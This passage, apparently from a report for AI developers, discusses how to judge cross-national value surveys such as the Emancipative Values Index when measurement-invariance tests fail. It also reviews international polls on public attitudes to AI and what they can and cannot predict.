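Schwartz and colleagues responded by revising the questionnaire and dividing the ten values into 19 narrower ones. Sokolov cites this as a good way to handle a failed test, since later studies found the revised measure approximately invariant across European nations. The revision separates self-direction in thought from self-direction in action, and conformity to rules from conformity to other people. These distinctions are useful for an AI model, which might reasonably encourage users to form their own opinions but be more careful about advising them to defy their families. A designer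 who wants to compare countries on autonomy and obedience would do better to start from this questionnaire than from the EVI. For countries outside Europe, they would need to collect new data and rerun the test before trusting the mean scores.

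## Deciding what to conclude when the comparability test fails

Few AI developers will collect new data in dozens of countries, so most will have to decide what to do with a scale that has failed a test of measurement invariance. Methodologists usually advise against comparing countries on such a scale. Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart challenged that advice in 2021, using the Emancipative Values Index (EVI) as their main example, and two teams of methodologists replied in the same journal. If Welzel's side is right, a designer can rank Nigeria and Sweden on the index despite Sokolov's results. Otherwise, part of that ranking could come from translation and response habits.

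### When nearly everyone gives the same answer

The loadings in an invariance test depend on how strongly people's answers to the items correlate within each country. Welzel and his co-authors argue that this disadvantages countries where answers cluster near the end of a closed scale, because such answers cannot correlate strongly, whatever the respondents think.

Suppose that 60% of people in an invented country say divorce is never justifiable and 95% say the same about homosexuality. Suppose also that their views fit together as neatly as possible, so that everyone who condemns divorce also condemns homosexuality. Of every 100 people, 60 condemn both, 35 condemn only homosexuality and 5 condemn neither. The correlation between two yes-or-no items is

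$$r = \frac{p_{12} - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who say yes to each item and $p_{12}$ is the share who say yes to both. Since $p_{12}$ can't be larger than the smaller share, its maximum here is 0.60. The highest possible correlation is therefore (0.60 − 0.57)/(0.490 × 0.218), or about 0.28.

In a second country, where the shares are 60% and 50%, the same pattern gives a correlation of 0.82. Views are equally orderly in both countries, but there is more agreement about homosexuality in the first. A researcher who saw only the two correlations might wrongly conclude that people in the first country barely connect the two subjects. In the abstract of a talk, *Measurement Equivalence?*, Welzel concludes that weak correlations within countries are poor evidence against a scale when country averages differ greatly.

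Kodai Kusano, Jaime Napier and John Jost found this pattern in 2025 when they analysed answers from 30 countries to eight statements about whether society is fair and works as it should. The standard model fitted poorly in countries such as Serbia, Lebanon and Greece, where most respondents agreed that the system was unfair. It reached acceptable scalar invariance only among six countries with very divided opinions, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia. Most of the samples consisted of students, but that doesn't affect the lesson for a designer, which is that keeping only the countries that pass can mean dropping the ones with the clearest consensus.

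Factor models designed for answers in ordered categories offer a technical remedy, though. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply that Welzel's side ignores these models. The models assume that a continuous attitude lies behind each answer and that a person says yes once it passes some threshold, and they estimate the correlation between the attitudes. In the invented country, such a model would put that correlation at 1, because nobody condemns divorce alone. With a real sample of 1,200, the estimate would be much less certain because it would depend heavily on the 60 people who don't condemn homosexuality.

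Sokolov had already used a method of this kind for nine of the EVI's twelve items, so the arithmetic can't easily explain why the items on children, gender equality and political voice failed. The percentages for China and Sweden point the same way. In China, 79% chose independence and 94% left obedience off their list, which limits the correlation between the two to 0.49. The limit for Sweden is lower, at 0.38, yet independence had a loading of 0.43 in Protestant Europe and only 0.11 in China's zone. (The percentages come from a later wave than the loadings, so this is a rough check.)

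Welzel's argument is stronger for the three items on sexual and reproductive choice, which use ten-point scales and which Sokolov did not treat as ordered categories. Where nearly everyone says homosexuality is never justifiable, that consensus may be why the item is weakly connected to the other two.

### Indexes whose items need not agree

Welzel's second defence is that the EVI is a formative measure, while these tests are meant for reflective ones. In a reflective measure, a latent variable causes the answers, so they should correlate. For example, respect for authority may lead someone to agree with several statements about obeying. In a formative measure, the answers add up to define the construct. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of a survey that counts how much alcohol people drink. Beer drinkers may never drink wine, but a researcher can still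 add up the units.

Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys*, writes one version of the formative model as

$$\eta = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$$

where the $x$ terms are a person's answers and the $w$ terms are weights that the researcher chooses, all equal in the EVI. On this reading, low correlations between its items are no fault at all, and a test that looks for similar correlations in every country is the wrong test.

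Welzel calls the underlying idea compositional substitutability, and Rudnev (2016) published Welzel's explanation in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. In his view, two populations can reach the same total through very different mixtures of answers, and the mixtures are interchangeable if the totals lead to the same outcomes. Welzel would not count the different make-up of the Chinese and British autonomy scores as a problem if equal scores went with, say, equal support for civil liberties.

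Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, asks how valuing independence in children could make up for intolerance of homosexuality. A score of 0.5 might mean that someone holds one of the two values without the other, or holds both moderately. In the alcohol example, beer and whisky can go into one total because each contains a measurable quantity of the same substance, but nobody has a unit that makes a point for independence on the EVI equal to a point for accepting divorce. This may be tolerable in a study of why some countries are democratic, but it is a serious defect in an alignment target, because users ask about a particular divorce or disobedient child, and a model can't tell from the total which views produced it.

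Rudnev also calls the formative approach "authoritarian", because the researcher declares that a concept exists without testing it against the data. Welzel answers that by this reasoning medicine could not define health. That is a fair answer, since researchers can choose a standard and measure how far people are from it, but choosing the standard is a value judgement. Sokolov describes the EVI as "normative measurement", because a country's score measures how close its respondents' answers are to the ideal of a liberal and equal society. A developer who trains a model to score highly on the index has adopted that ideal and should defend it openly, without claiming that the world's respondents asked for it.

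The EVI is also probably not formative. Sokolov imagines that the next World Values Survey leaves out one of the index's four groups of items. Judging by how researchers use the index, they could estimate the missing scores fairly well from the other three groups and would expect much the same links with democracy, as with a reflective measure. With a formative measure, such as one of how much people drink, answers about beer could not replace missing answers about spirits. Meuleman and colleagues add that Welzel's side gives too little theoretical argument for the formative reading and doesn't discuss how much harder it makes validation.

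In Welzel's theory, prosperity changes what individuals value, their values change how they act, and their actions change institutions. Sokolov argues that testing this theory requires comparable measures of individual values, so its supporters can't set aside problems with those measures by saying that only national averages matter.

Some survey measures fit the formative description. Sokolov accepts it for the scale of authoritarian ideas of democracy, which failed even configural invariance. People who think that army rule is democratic have no particular reason to think that clerics should interpret the laws. Across countries, a repression score explains 63.5% of the differences on the army item, and average religiosity explains 53.4% on the religious item. A general habit of agreeing with statements explains 20% and 26% respectively. The two misunderstandings seem to have separate causes,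 so there was little reason to expect a single latent variable behind them.

### What links to other variables can prove

Welzel and Inglehart argued in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that researchers should judge a measure mainly by its nomological validity, meaning whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts. They reported that their value measures explained 60% to 80% of the differences between about 100 countries on several dozen indicators of development, cultural legacy and institutional performance.

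Random noise could not produce links that strong. Sokolov's 2021 slides show that noise normally has the opposite effect. Suppose each country's average contains an error that is unrelated to its true value and to the outcome. The slope that a researcher estimates, $\beta^*$, is then smaller than the true slope $\beta$:

$$\beta^* = \lambda\beta, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{variance of true averages}}{\text{variance of true averages} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

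If errors account for 20% of the variance in country averages, the estimated slope is 80% of the true one. Such errors lead researchers to underestimate the importance of values.

But errors may be related to the outcome. For example, people in democracies may feel more pressure to sound tolerant to an interviewer. That would raise their EVI scores and strengthen the correlation between the EVI and democracy, so the bias would make the index look more valid. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, use simulations and earlier research on intelligence and response styles to show that findings can match a theory's predictions and still contain systematic bias. They also find evidence of such bias in the World Values Survey's choice items. Meuleman and colleagues make the related logical point that checking a score against other variables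 across countries already assumes that the score is comparable.

Errors that two survey measures share are especially risky because they can distort the correlation between them. Sokolov tested the link between acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality and willingness to fight for one's country. The correlation was −0.50 with plain country averages and −0.44 after he adjusted the acceptance scores for measurement error. The link held, but the plain averages had somewhat overstated it. An outcome from outside the survey, such as life expectancy, at least can't share the survey's translation errors.

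Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answer both teams in *Against the Mainstream* (2023). They restate, with a mathematical proof, that differences between country averages on closed scales alone produce failed tests. They add that these failures don't affect how well the EVI explains and predicts other variables. Even if both claims are correct, the gaps between countries could be the wrong size, because a correlation would be the same if every gap were twice as large.

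A strong correlation also doesn't show that each country's score is accurate. The EVI correlates at 0.83 with an index of effective democracy, but a typical country's democracy score still differs from the one its EVI score predicts by more than half a standard deviation. An error of that size in Nigeria's EVI score could easily go unnoticed.

The EVI's correlation with effective democracy is also weak evidence for some of its items, including obedience. Sokolov found that the choice and equality items alone explained 66% of the differences in effective democracy, against 69% for the whole index. The autonomy items, which include obedience, had a correlation of only 0.57 with effective democracy.

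### The argument over system justification

Kusano and colleagues went further than asking researchers to tolerate failed tests, arguing that adjusting scores for comparability can make them worse. Psychologists developed invariance testing partly to keep intelligence and selection tests fair to individuals, whose group's culture was supposed to be irrelevant. Kusano and colleagues say the same procedure may remove the differences that researchers studying cultures want to find.

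Kusano and colleagues adjusted their eight-item scale by the alignment method, which flagged 52% of the loadings and intercepts as different across countries, far above the usual limits. The adjusted country averages correlated at only 0.44 with the unadjusted ones, and Turkey, Serbia and Greece moved from the bottom of the scale to slightly above India. The unadjusted averages correlated more strongly with social mobility and with the World Bank's indicators of good governance (0.60 for governance). The researchers concluded that the unadjusted averages were the better measure and that the adjustment had hidden real differences.

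*The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on Kusano and colleagues' article, agrees that invariance should not be a gatekeeper but disputes this way of choosing between scores. In a simulation designed to resemble their data, differences in intercepts between countries generally made the correlations weaker and unstable. The differences inflated the correlations when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct and suppressed them when it ran in the opposite direction. The plain averages' stronger link with governance could therefore mean that they are more accurate or that they are more biased. Kusano and colleagues had controlled for average age and the share of women in each sample, but the commentary argues that such controls on the total score can't repair bias in individual items.

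Kusano and colleagues recount a disagreement about Libya that shows why statistics alone won't settle what to conclude when the comparability test fails. Almost all Libyan respondents reject homosexuality, which is a crime there. Fischer and colleagues think the law may bias the answers, since people may not want to approve of a crime in front of an interviewer. Welzel's side sees the law and the answers as parts of the same repressive culture. Both accounts predict near-unanimous answers and a strong correlation with legal repression.

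Which account is right matters for a model that talks to Libyans in private. If respondents are sincere, the average is accurate even though the item fails the test. If many are afraid, a model trained on their answers would repeat views they don't hold. A list experiment like the one Robinson and Tannenberg used in China would give better evidence.

### How far averages can be trusted

Welzel's side also relies on averaging, but averaging doesn't remove errors that a whole country shares, and how much those errors distort the results varies from scale to scale. Bratt measured this distortion for trust, using answers from 546,954 people in 39 countries over eleven rounds of the European Social Survey, from 2002 to 2024. Three questions covered trust in other people, and three covered trust in parliament, politicians and the legal system.

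Neither the social trust scale nor the political trust scale reached exact scalar invariance across countries. Bratt compared each country's composite score, the plain average of its items, with a score adjusted by the alignment method. Within each round, the two scores correlated at 0.994 to 0.999 for social trust and at 0.983 to 0.998 for political trust. The adjustment made almost no difference to a simple description of which European countries are more trusting.

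Adjusting the scores made more difference to the uncertainty. For social trust, the confidence intervals of different countries overlapped by 3.0% to 5.5% with composite scores, depending on the round, and by 4.7% to 8.4% with adjusted scores. Composite scores made countries look more clearly distinct than they were, and recalculating the intervals by repeatedly resampling the respondents didn't correct this. If a developer sets different targets for two countries because their composite-score intervals don't overlap, the adjusted scores may leave that difference in doubt.

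Trends within a country were less reliable too. In most countries, the composite and adjusted scores for political trust had a correlation above 0.97 over the years, but it was 0.90 in the United Kingdom and 0.79 in Belgium. A plain average may be good enough to compare Belgium with Denmark this year but not to decide whether Belgian opinion has shifted enough to justify retraining a model.

Bratt also found a case in which the invariance test failed to detect a known problem. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the tenth round let people fill in the questionnaire themselves, while the others kept interviewers. Reported trust fell only in the countries that switched, and it recovered in the next round, when the interviewers returned. The answers from the two groups of countries were clearly not comparable, yet the alignment method flagged fewer differences than in the rounds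 before and after. For political trust, it flagged 18% of loadings and intercepts, compared with 27% in the round before and 23% in the round after.

The likely reason is that people gave lower answers to all the trust items when no interviewer was present, and these tests miss that kind of uniform shift. This is good evidence against methodologists' common claim that passing an invariance test guarantees comparability. It also limits what we can conclude from the close match between composite and adjusted scores, because a shift shared by every item makes both wrong.

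The trust results don't justify using the EVI. Bratt's items correlated well with one another in most countries, and all the countries took part in one carefully run, mostly European survey. Kusano and colleagues applied the same kind of adjustment to a different scale and got a correlation of 0.44. The World Values Survey's scale of liberal ideas about democracy falls in between. Sokolov found that its plain averages followed the adjusted ones closely across 60 countries, but some countries changed rank considerably. A designer should compare the plain and adjusted averages for the scale in question and plot each country, since a correlation of 0.98 can hide one or two countries that are badly out of place.

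### Matching the evidence to the claim

A developer may not need to compare countries at all, though the two sides often argue about whether countries are "comparable" as if that were a single question. A model that should answer as Nigerians do needs only an accurate record of Nigerians' answers. The EVI's failure across cultural zones doesn't matter for this purpose if the developer uses the separate questions instead of the total score. When testing the model, the developer should also use the wording that respondents heard, in the same language.

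Judging an individual user by a score requires more evidence than comparing averages does. Sočan shows in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that, even with scalar invariance, equal scores from two countries can be treated as equal values only if the countries also have equal latent averages and equally reliable scores. Suppose two users both score 7 on a ten-point scale with a reliability of 0.7, but the average is 4 in one user's country and 6 in the other's. Part of any unusually high score is probably error, so the best estimate moves towards the country's average. The estimate is 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 6.1 for the first user and 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7 for the second. With a reliability of 0.9, the estimates would be 6.7 and 6.9.

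Kusano and colleagues accept that invariance matters when a test is used to select individuals. Scoring users' values to decide what advice a model gives them involves a similar judgement about individuals, so the researchers' case for relaxing the rules doesn't extend to it. Asking the user about the matter at hand would usually be better.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
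| One country's distribution | 40% of adults choose obedience | A sound sample, a checked translation and some assurance that people answered honestly. Invariance across countries is unnecessary. |
| A ranking | Swedes accept divorce more than Pakistanis do | The same order from plain and adjusted averages, similar interview methods, and a gap too large for plausible bias to reverse. |
| The size of a gap | Acceptance is 0.3 higher in one country than in another | At least approximate scalar invariance, adjusted averages with their wider margins of error, and a separate check for bias that shifts every item. For a single item, interviews about how people understood it. |
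| An individual's score | This user values autonomy more than that one | Scalar invariance, high reliability, and similar reliability and averages in both countries. A direct question to the user is usually better. |
| A link to an outcome | Countries that accept divorce are more democratic | An outcome measured outside the survey, controls for response habits, and separate results for each component. For links within countries, metric invariance. The direction of a link is safer to report than its strength. |

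## Checking whether general values predict attitudes to AI

AI developers would benefit most from a link between general values and what people want from AI. If that link were strong, a developer who knew how Mexicans answer questions about authority, autonomy and risk could guess how they would feel about an AI tutor or doctor without running a new poll.

Existing data allow a rough check. Ipsos (2026), a polling company, asked 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries whether products and services using AI make them excited. Nine of these countries are also in the earlier table on obedience and strong leaders. Across the nine, excitement about AI correlates at only about 0.1 with choosing obedience as a quality for children, but at about 0.7 with approval of a strong leader. Both questions are supposedly about authority, so the designer's prediction would depend on which one they chose. Nine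 countries are also too few to estimate the second correlation precisely, and it could plausibly be between 0.1 and 0.9.

Measures of risk don't seem to predict attitudes to AI any better. France scores far above Sweden on Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index, but Swedes are more likely than the French to say that AI makes them nervous (57% against 49%).

### How much countries differ

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research institutes around the world ask the same questions, asked about specific uses of AI in its 2024 module. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses how about 42,000 adults in 29 countries answered three of the questions. On average, about 60% worry that AI and other machines will take over many human jobs in the next ten years, 57% would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, and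 about half would be uncomfortable having a robot operate on them.

How countries rank in their concern about AI depends on what it is used for. Americans are more worried than average about jobs (68%) and more uncomfortable than average with driverless cars, but close to the average on surgery. People in Japan and South Korea are comparatively comfortable with both driverless cars and surgery. The Philippines has the highest concern on all three questions. A designer who labelled the United States "anxious about AI" would therefore be wrong about surgery.

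Differences between countries account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in these answers, so a person's nationality is a weak predictor of whether they are worried. The share of people who are worried can still differ noticeably between countries. With an intraclass correlation of 6% and an average of 60%, most countries would fall between roughly 49% and 70%, and a few would be further out, as Finland (43%) and the Philippines (82%) are on jobs. Some of the gaps may reflect timing, because fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, and respondents in countries that finished early answered before most people had used a chatbot.

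An older survey gives almost the same figure. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, used telephone interviews from December 2019 to March 2020, in which Pew Research Center asked 32,330 adults in 20 economies whether the development of AI had been mostly a good or a bad thing for society. The share answering "good" ranged from 43% in France to 85% in India, and the economy where people lived explained 5% to 7% of the variation, depending on the analysis. Rice and Wu left out the 14% who answered "both" or "neither", didn't know or refused, so opinion was less settled than these percentages suggest.

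Neither survey has many poor countries, and a wider range of countries could produce a larger figure. The World Risk Poll has much better coverage, and its 2019 edition asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country. Rice and Wu cite an analysis by Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, who found that the answers varied greatly around the world. But Rice and Wu point out that studies of this kind typically report only percentages and cross-tabulations and don't test what explains the differences.

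### Why Pew and Gallup disagree

In September 2026, Pew and Gallup published polls five days apart, each covering 37 countries, with nearly opposite headlines. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported pessimism about jobs and inequality, with concern especially widespread in high-income countries. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighs concern, although people in Western countries are very worried.

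Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In June 2026, 9% said more excited, 52% more concerned and 37% equally both. Suppose a woman expects AI to improve medicine but is slightly more worried about her job. Pew's question would record only her concern, while a question about whether she is optimistic would count her as an optimist.

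Ipsos asks about the two feelings separately, so a person can report both. The table shows the results for seven countries and the share of people in each who think products and services should have to disclose their use of AI.

| Country | Excited (%) | Nervous (%) | AI use should be disclosed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83 | 40 | 86 |
| India | 79 | 63 | 83 |
| South Korea | 74 | 40 | 84 |
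| Brazil | 52 | 41 | 72 |
| Japan | 47 | 31 | 68 |
| United States | 33 | 64 | 82 |
| Great Britain | 29 | 62 | 85 |
| Average of 32 countries | 51 | 50 | 80 |

At least 42% of Indians must have said that AI makes them both excited and nervous. Across the 32 countries, the two feelings are nearly unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.2. Any question that makes people choose between them loses much of this information. Pew's middle option, "equally", doesn't recover it, because someone who feels strongly both ways and someone who hardly cares can both choose it.

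Brazilians' attitudes to AI can look very different depending on the question. According to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news summary of Pew's country results, 52% of Brazilians are more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in the United States. In the Ipsos poll, more Brazilians are excited than nervous. In a third poll, described in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, Brazil was among the countries where people were most likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on society.

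The questions differ in topic as well as in the feelings they measure. South Koreans are among the most likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates (76%), yet South Korea is one of the few countries in Pew's survey where more people are excited than concerned about AI. Someone can enjoy using AI every day and still expect it to put people out of work.

Survey results also depend on who takes part. Ipsos interviews mostly online and leaves out people aged 75 and over. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found in 2025 that older people, people with less education and those who use the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. An online sample misses many of these people, especially in poorer countries, so it will tend to look more enthusiastic than the population. Pew's survey used a mixture of telephone, face-to-face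 and online interviews. Gallup directed some of that fieldwork, so a general difference in how well the two organisations interview people is unlikely to explain their different headline results.

The choice of countries can also determine whether excitement or nervousness about AI appears more widespread. In the Ipsos poll, excitement is more common than nervousness in 17 of the 32 countries. Replacing two of those 17 with countries where nervousness is more common, such as Canada, would reverse the majority. Pew and Gallup each covered 37 countries, but a list with more African and Asian countries will usually produce a more optimistic overall result.

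These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them by asking the same people both Pew's and Gallup's questions. A designer doesn't need to decide which headline is right. An education company planning an AI tutor in Brazil, for example, would learn little from either, because neither covers how Brazilian parents feel about AI tutors.

### Trust in institutions and in online information

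In Rice and Wu's data, the best individual predictor of how much a person liked AI was whether they thought science had been good for society. The second best was trust in institutions, which Rice and Wu measured by averaging trust in the national government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders on a scale from 1 to 4.

Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of calling AI good for society by 1.66. For example, someone with a 50% chance of saying "good" would have a 62% chance with one more point of trust. The association was significant in all of the 20 economies except India, South Korea and Taiwan, where opinion of AI was very favourable anyway. Trust in business leaders was the strongest predictor of opinion of AI, while trust in the military didn't predict it.

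Religiousness is the closest thing to a general value in this analysis. More religious people were slightly less positive about AI, but religiousness explained only about 0.4% of the variation in attitudes once Rice and Wu accounted for the other variables. Trust explained 1.3%, views of science 2% and the economy where people lived 5%. The whole model explained about 14%, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

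*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) used a 2023 online survey of 30,994 people in 35 countries to examine whether people would give particular roles to AI. On average, 76% would use an AI companion, 61% would talk to an AI service about a mental health problem, 50% would let an AI teach their child and 45% would let one diagnose them.

The wording probably exaggerates the gap between the companion and the doctor. The companion in the question would "support me in day-to-day tasks", which sounds more like a personal assistant than a friend. The mental health problem was "minor", but the survey had no question about a minor medical complaint. The doctor figure also varies widely between countries, from 26% to 71%.

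Trust in online information was the strongest predictor for every role. The predicted chance of accepting an AI doctor was 30% for people one standard deviation below average on trust and 55% for people one standard deviation above. However, the article labels a score of 5 on the trust question "completely trust" and then says that higher scores mean less trust, so anyone relying on the result should check the coding in the data. The predicted chance was also higher for men (49%) than for women (35%).

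Yankouskaya and colleagues then compared countries as if their people had the same levels of trust, optimism, life satisfaction, loneliness and anxiety. The gap between the most and least willing countries was still nearly 30 percentage points. They attribute it to national context, which could include culture. But they didn't measure values, so the gap could equally come from wealth, the quality of local doctors and schools, or differences in how people answer surveys. For example, a parent in a country with few qualified teachers may accept an AI teacher because the alternative is worse. By their figures, differences between countries account for only about 7% of the total variation in willingness, much the same as in the ISSP.

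Trust depends partly on how institutions behave and can fall after a scandal without anyone's ideals changing, so it isn't the kind of value that the World Values Survey's questions on obedience or divorce measure. A designer who finds low trust in AI in a country has learned something about the reputation of AI and the companies behind it, but perhaps nothing about how much autonomy people there want.

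### Democracy and individualism

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) is the most direct test of a value dimension. It compares average acceptance of AI in 47 countries, taken from a 2024–2025 online survey of 48,340 people, with the Economist Intelligence Unit's index of democracy. People in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI. A country one standard deviation higher on democracy was 0.70 standard deviations lower on acceptance.

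After Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for age, sex, education, income per head and AI literacy, the 0.70 fell to 0.24. AI literacy here means what people say they know about AI, how well they think they can use it, and how many have had training. The link with democracy remained when they removed China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017. The 2017 scores make it unlikely that the pattern arose because the recent spread of AI weakened democracy.

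They suggest that people who live with opaque government decisions get used to them and so mind less when an AI's decisions are opaque. Another possibility is that people in authoritarian countries are reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. The survey was online, which may make respondents more candid, but they may still worry about who can see their answers. The difference matters to a designer because people who really mind opacity less may accept an AI that doesn't explain itself, while people who are only being careful may not.

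Kiss and Rosa-García also added a measure of individualism that Michael Minkov and Anneli Kaasa built from World Values Survey questions. It was available for 42 of the countries. The table gives the change in each attitude, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation rise in individualism.

| Also in the model | Acceptance of AI | Perceived trustworthiness | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
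| Democracy | −0.42 | −0.54 | −0.51 |
| Democracy, age, sex, education and income | −0.25 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| All of these and AI literacy | 0.03 | −0.21 | −0.14 |

Before adjusting for other variables, people in individualistic countries seem warier of AI. For trustworthiness and trust, this remains true after accounting for income and the other demographic variables. After AI literacy is added to the model, individualism has no link with acceptance, and its links with trustworthiness and trust are not statistically significant at the 5% level. If a designer already knows how familiar a country's people are with AI, the country's individualism score does almost nothing to help predict acceptance.

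That doesn't prove that values are unimportant. Values could affect whether people try AI, so controlling for experience could remove part of their real effect. Attitudes to AI could also affect experience, since people who like AI have more reason to learn about it. The last row uses twelve variables to explain differences between only 42 countries, so its estimates are fragile.

The test is also narrow because it covers only one dimension, individualism. Kiss and Rosa-García decided against using Hofstede's other dimensions or the Global Preferences Survey, which measures willingness to take risks, because too few countries overlapped. A larger study by S. Wang included Hofstede's dimensions in 20 countries. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues report in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) that Wang found sociodemographic factors were the main explanation for attitudes to AI, with men,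 younger people and better-educated people more positive.

Even a much stronger result would be of limited use for predicting individuals' attitudes. If countries account for 6% of the variation between people, a value dimension that explained half of the differences between countries would explain only 3% of the variation between people. Within each country, people's own values might predict their attitudes better, but testing that requires asking the same people about their values and about AI. None of these studies did that with a full set of value questions.

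### Germany, China and the weighing of risks

Researchers who compare two countries often attribute the differences to culture. Brauner and colleagues compared 52 people in Germany with 60 in China, whom they recruited through their own social networks. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 possible developments, such as AI driving cars or supervising private life, for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value.

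The Chinese participants saw less risk and more benefit than the Germans. On a scale from −100 to 100, they gave the AI developments an average value of about 20, while the Germans gave them about −12. Brauner and colleagues had expected the Germans to be more critical on account of their individualism and concern for privacy, and the averages were consistent with that.

The way participants combined risks and benefits fits the stereotype less well. In a regression on the Chinese ratings, perceived risk and perceived benefit had almost equal weight (−0.46 and 0.48). In the German ratings, benefit had about twice the weight of risk (0.72 against −0.34). The Germans saw more risk than the Chinese did, but risk counted for less when they judged whether a development was good. Making a product more useful might therefore do more to win over these German participants than adding warnings would.

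The two groups also gave similar answers to a question about their general willingness to take risks, so risk tolerance is unlikely to explain the difference in their views of AI. But the participants were mostly young and well educated, and the samples were too small and unrepresentative to describe either country. Brauner and colleagues also didn't measure individualism or any other cultural value, so their results show that these two groups differed but not that culture caused the difference.

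*User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing autonomy. The researchers asked 11,259 daily users of smart devices or AI tools whether technology made them do things they didn't want to do. People who felt autonomous in this sense trusted AI more in Ireland, Finland and Poland and less in South Africa, but there was no association in the other eight countries. People who felt that technology brought them closer to others trusted AI more in all twelve.

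Cvetkovic and colleagues suggest that Ireland's result may reflect its high score for self-expression on the World Values Survey's cultural map, though they warn against explaining a national result by a single factor. The United States and Australia are also towards the self-expression end, but autonomy made no significant difference to trust in AI there. Feeling in control of one's phone is different from believing that people should run their own lives, so these results are at best indirect evidence about autonomy as a value.

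### Whether attitudes to AI are comparable

Attitude scales for AI need the same invariance tests as value scales. Yankouskaya and colleagues checked whether willingness to use an AI doctor, teacher, mental health adviser and companion reflects one general attitude. A model with a single latent variable fitted very well (CFI 0.962, RMSEA 0.034), but they fitted it to all 35 countries together. This doesn't test measurement invariance, because pooling the countries can hide differences between them in loadings and intercepts.

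Cvetkovic and colleagues checked their scales in more detail and found that their measure of confidence in learning to use AI was consistently reliable across the twelve countries. That is reassuring for their analysis of what correlates with trust within each country, but it doesn't justify comparing the countries' averages, because equally reliable scales can still have different intercepts. They measured trust in AI itself with a single question, which can't be tested for invariance. The same is true of the headline questions from Pew and Ipsos.

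In the Ipsos results, Indians are more likely than average to say that AI excites them, that it makes them nervous, that they understand it and that companies should disclose its use. Japanese respondents are below average on all four. These differences could be real, but a national habit of agreeing or not agreeing with statements would produce the same pattern. Subtracting the percentage who are nervous from the percentage who are excited removes the effect of a habit that raises both equally. The result is 16 points for both India (79 minus 63) and Japan (47 minus 31), although their levels of excitement are 32 points apart.

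Unfamiliarity with AI adds another difficulty. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe preparing questions for more than 140 countries in Gallup's 2026 World Poll. They point out that wording clear in one country may confuse people in another, because awareness and use of AI vary so much. Even when two respondents understand every word of a question, one may be thinking of a chatbot and the other of a robot from a film.

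General questions may also miss differences that specific ones reveal. Brauner and colleagues asked participants to complete a standard scale of general attitudes to AI as well as rate the 71 developments. The German and Chinese groups scored almost the same on the scale's positive half (4.32 and 4.34) and didn't differ significantly on its negative half, even though they valued the developments very differently. Before comparing countries on a general AI scale, a designer should run a multigroup invariance test and check whether the scores match people's reactions to the product.

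### What people want AI to do

Whether people like AI is a separate question from how they want it to behave. Someone who is excited about AI may want a chatbot that follows every instruction or one that argues back. Someone who is nervous about AI may want it to refuse more requests, or may only want it kept out of hiring decisions and have no opinion about how it answers questions. Nearly all the poll questions are about whether AI is good, safe or welcome, rather than how it should behave.

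The Ipsos question about disclosure is one of the few that concern conduct. Agreement ranges from 68% in Japan to 91% in Indonesia, a clear majority in every country. Excitement ranges from 26% to 83% and predicts agreement poorly, with a correlation of about 0.2 across the 32 countries. China and Great Britain are 54 points apart on excitement but one point apart on disclosure. A designer would probably be wrong to assume that enthusiastic Chinese users care less than sceptical British ones about knowing when they are dealing with AI.

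The question is about "products and services" and what they "should have to" disclose, so it is partly about regulation. Someone who agrees may want a label on the packaging and not a reminder in every conversation. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing. The figure supports being open about AI use by default in all 32 countries, but a developer would need to ask users how often and in what form they want to be told.

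Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) also reports that 46% of people would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers, including a majority in 15 of the 32 countries. This is closer to a question about how a chatbot should answer, though people who would trust the tool no less might still prefer that advertisers not influence it.

Some of the developments in Brauner and colleagues' study are also about conduct. Participants in both countries liked the idea of AI explaining its decisions, with average ratings of 75 in Germany and 33 in China. The two groups disagreed sharply about AI knowing people's secrets, which the Germans rated at −100 on average and the Chinese at 17. Each average comes from only about a dozen people, so these results are more useful as ideas for a larger survey than as evidence of what people in either country want.

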